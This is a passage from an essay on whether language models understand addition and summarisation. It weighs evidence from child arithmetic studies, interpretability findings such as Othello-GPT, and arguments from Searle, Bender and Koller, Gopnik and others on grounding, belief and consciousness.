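Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins watched four- and five-year-olds discover a new way to add. The children did seven sums a day for about 30 sessions, and seven of the nine began to count on from the larger number. Some didn't realise that they had changed methods, and said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one was a similar mistake, and neither mistake shows that the child or the model can't add.

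The children also adapted quickly. When the researchers set sums like 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, children started from the larger number more often, going from 15% to 65% of the sums they counted within two sessions. They kept using the method when the sums became easier again. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so it can't carry an improvement like this from one conversation to the next unless its developers add some form of memory or retrain it.

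### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish between grasping concepts, facts and principles, and none of the three requires a model to work like a person. They support each one with findings about the internal workings of neural networks.

For concepts, Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds when a text names the Golden Gate Bridge, describes it in another language or comes with a picture of it. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge, so it doesn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature influences what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz also mention features that respond to requests for a summary, though recognising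 such a request is much easier than finding a text's main point.

They call the grasp of facts "state-of-the-world understanding", and their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. It never saw a board or the rules. Its moves were nearly always legal, even in games with an opening that the researchers had kept out of its training.

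Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When researchers altered the part that recorded one disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. One of the researchers, Kenneth Li, compared the network to a crow that listens through a window while two people play, and starts calling out legal moves. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

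For principles, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on the small networks that replaced memorised sums with addition on a clock.

These examples show that networks of this type can form concepts, keep track of facts and find principles, but not that a chatbot does all three when it adds two numbers or summarises a notice. The clock networks learned only one kind of sum, and an Othello board is far simpler than a town with a closed bridge. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules worked well enough when few squares were left.

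### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz concede that a language model runs a "motley mix" of many different mechanisms in parallel. For example, when Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses at least two paths. One responds to words such as "plays" and makes every sport a more likely answer, while the other connects his name to basketball.

The mechanisms also vary in quality. In one experiment, researchers removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning stayed largely intact. Some models have a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the argument sounds plausible, can outweigh that circuit. These models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument in which apples are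 "institutions" than one in which they are fruits.

Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them, and that people try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. They conclude that models have some understanding, but that it can't justify the trust we give to a mind that works as a person's does.

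Siegler's simulation gives a reason to doubt this contrast. It selected suitable methods without any central control, using only a record of each one's speed and accuracy. Some of the order in children's arithmetic may come from equally simple learning. The contrast is more convincing for scientists, who deliberately look for a single law behind many facts, than for a child adding 5 and 3.

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles a model learned in training from principles it discovers while working on a new problem. They thought models were usually weaker at discovering principles, and cited ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Newer models score highly on the original version of those puzzles, so that judgment now needs qualifying.

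### The charge of human-centred bias

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are biased when they hold models to human standards without a good reason. One form of this bias, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of ability. The other, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one.

One example is an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It was given a passage about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. With only a few repetitions, it answered that the jars were too big. With more, it correctly chose the glow sticks. Its weights were the same each time, so the wrong answer didn't show that it lacked the ability to solve the problem.

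Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they don't think those abilities set the conditions for everything else. An obvious objection is that human thought is the natural yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. But if the definition of adding included having a brain, no computer could ever add, whatever experiments showed.

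Their charge is fair against anyone who rejects Claude's method for 36 + 59 only because no pupil uses it. It doesn't apply to critics who point to failures, such as the models that could add ordinary digits but not invented symbols, and it doesn't answer those who think even a general and faultless method falls short of understanding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and these would remain even if models never made mistakes.

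### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle imagined that he was locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. Searle's target was the claim that computer programs of the time could understand simple stories. He later set out the argument in steps:

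1. A program handles symbols only by their form.
2. Thoughts have content, which means that they are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form isn't enough to give them content.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third step. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and the one that speaks English wouldn't know what the other understood. This shows that Searle can't conclude that the system doesn't understand Chinese just because he doesn't, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

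The Chinese room argument seems less convincing if the task is addition. Suppose the rulebook covers sums in the invented letters used to test models, so that the man inside answers "rih" to "hyr + ive". With practice, he would notice that adding "u" changes nothing, and that adding "d" repeatedly runs through all ten letters before a new column begins. He could work out that "u" is zero and "d" is one, and then identify the rest. It is much less clear that he could work out, from shapes alone, that a Chinese character stood for a bridge.

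Searle made no exception for arithmetic. He accepted that people say an adding machine knows how to add, but he thought they were speaking figuratively.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020. They imagined two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders.

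The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply with the kind of praise such news usually gets. Then a bear attacks her. She says she has some sticks and asks how to defend herself, but the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that nobody can learn this link from words alone, which are all that the octopus in their thought experiment has, and all that a language model trained only on text has. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises the same objection: statistical patterns in text shape everything a model writes, without any causal contact with what the text describes.

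Othello-GPT is good evidence against the claim that words alone can't reveal anything about what lies behind them. It received only lists of moves, yet it developed an internal record of the board. But a list of moves determines exactly where every disc is, whereas messages between islanders leave out most of what is on the islands. A language model could give the islander sensible advice because, unlike the octopus, it has read millions of people's descriptions of bears, sticks and much else. Bender and Koller could still say that the advice has meaning only because people wrote the texts behind it and the islander can interpret it.

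Many current models learn from images as well as text. Searle's critics suggested a similar addition, giving the program a camera, but he replied that the camera would just send more symbols into the room.

Bender and Koller also applied their argument to arithmetic. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", which it failed to do, and argued that such problems were beyond any model trained on text alone. That prediction was wrong, since GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B learned only from text and both correctly answered more than three-quarters of sums with numbers up to 99.

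The prediction probably failed because numbers depend heavily on their relations to one another. Eight is one more than seven and the sum of three and five, and text contains many examples of such relations. Unlike Livingstone's monkeys, a model may never learn what eight drops of juice taste like, but it doesn't need to know this to add.

### Belief

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul's proposal that language models have "instrumental knowledge" and possibly knowledge of the world. Yildirim and Paul treat a model's appropriate outputs as evidence that it has inferred the structure of a task. Goddu and colleagues dispute that such outputs show causal understanding. They also argue that the proposal wrongly treats language models as agents rather than just models.

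The argument about agents is roughly that knowing something requires believing it, and only an agent can believe anything. A language model represents patterns in text, much as a map represents a city, and a map of Paris doesn't believe that the Seine runs through it. On this argument, a language model therefore knows nothing.

One reply is that a chatbot is often more than a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adjusts what it does in response. A language model can meet this definition when surrounding software lets it run a program, read the error message and try again. But a system could do all this without believing anything, unless belief is just behaving in the right way.

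The philosopher Daniel Dennett held something close to that view, arguing that we can best explain and predict some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that people adopt this attitude very easily. Even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that this tendency doesn't make every such description wrong.

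Neither task clearly requires belief. A person can summarise a pamphlet arguing that the earth is flat without believing it. She needs to keep track of what the author claims, and a good summary will attribute those claims to the author. Someone checking a sum may likewise work out the result from two figures she knows are wrong. If Goddu and colleagues are right, a model that wrote 834 wouldn't know that this was the answer, but it might still have a general method for finding it.

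### Passing on what others know

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is intelligent, just as it would be to ask whether a library is. In her view, models are a cultural technology, like writing and printing, which lets people use what others have found out. Children also learn from others, but they explore the world and test their own ideas about how it works, whereas a model trained on text imitates the results of other people's exploration.

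In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, Alison Gopnik gave an example of what imitation can miss. The task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to draw around. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, while several models of the time chose it less often.

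Gopnik's comparison of models to libraries explains a lot about where models' abilities come from, but the origin of an ability doesn't determine whether it involves understanding. Nearly everyone who can carry digits learned the method from someone else, and such teaching sometimes produces understanding. A library also can't add two 100-digit numbers that nobody has added before, or summarise a notice that the council wrote this morning.

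Training on checked answers weakens the comparison further, because a model that tries many solutions and is rewarded for the correct ones is no longer only copying what people wrote. It still doesn't explore the world as a child does, since developers choose the problems and a program marks the answers. That may be enough exploration for arithmetic, but good summaries are harder to discover this way because people have to judge them.

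### What a summary is about and who it is for

These arguments are more persuasive for summaries than for sums. The notice is about a real bridge, and its readers need to catch buses. Keller and Eisenmann cite Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's account, in which understanding consists of causal knowledge about concepts, which are mental models of the self and of things outside it. To summarise the notice, a system needs some of this knowledge, such as that a closed bridge stops buses from crossing and that a diversion can make people late.

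But people get much of their knowledge of this kind from words. A historian can summarise a report of a medieval siege without having seen a siege, and someone who has never taken a bus can learn why a diversion matters. A faithful summary also has to match its source, and the model is given the whole source. It can report that six weeks is only the council's estimate for the repairs without visiting Mill Road.

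A model's lack of contact with the world matters more when the source leaves something out. Suppose the notice says that the footpath will stay open but mentions elsewhere that workers will remove the ramp. Someone who uses a wheelchair would see at once that this closes the footpath to them. A model could reach the same conclusion if people have written enough about ramps and wheelchairs, but the model depends on what they thought worth writing down. It also can't go and look at the footpath when the notice is unclear.

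Bender and Koller's point about intention raises another difficulty. A colleague who summarises the notice for you wants you to catch your bus. A model may want nothing, in which case the purpose comes entirely from the person who asked. This may make little difference to the user if the model works out from the request what the reader needs. It matters more for the reader's confidence, because a colleague who cares whether you catch your bus has a reason to mention something you forgot to ask about, while a model will do so only if its training happened to encourage it.

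### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle tied understanding to consciousness. He argued that a mental state can be about something only if its owner could, in principle, become conscious of it. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. The philosopher David Bourget argues more specifically that fully grasping a thought consists in consciously experiencing its content.

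Others leave consciousness out. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without mentioning experience. Henk de Regt holds that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. His view counts against using that feeling as a test, though a being could be conscious without having it.

Anyone who says understanding requires consciousness also has to show that models lack it. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that language models aren't conscious. He starts from the premise that a scientific theory of consciousness must be refutable and non-trivial. Other systems, such as a vast table like Block's, could give exactly the same outputs as a language model for the same inputs. Hoel claims that no theory meeting his requirements could count those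 systems as conscious, and that language models are too similar to them to be an exception. Theories that link consciousness to continual learning do meet his requirements, and people keep learning in a way that current models don't.

This argument applies only to current models. A model that kept learning from every conversation would fall outside it, though that wouldn't prove the model was conscious. Hoel's conclusion also bears on understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, which is the claim in dispute.

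Everyday arithmetic gives some reason to doubt the claim. A cashier can add up a few prices correctly while thinking about her holiday, and nobody would say that she has stopped understanding addition. Searle could answer that it is enough that she is able to attend to the prices. On his view, a machine that could never be conscious of what it was doing would not understand addition, even if it used exactly her method, explained it as well as she can and applied it to every new case.
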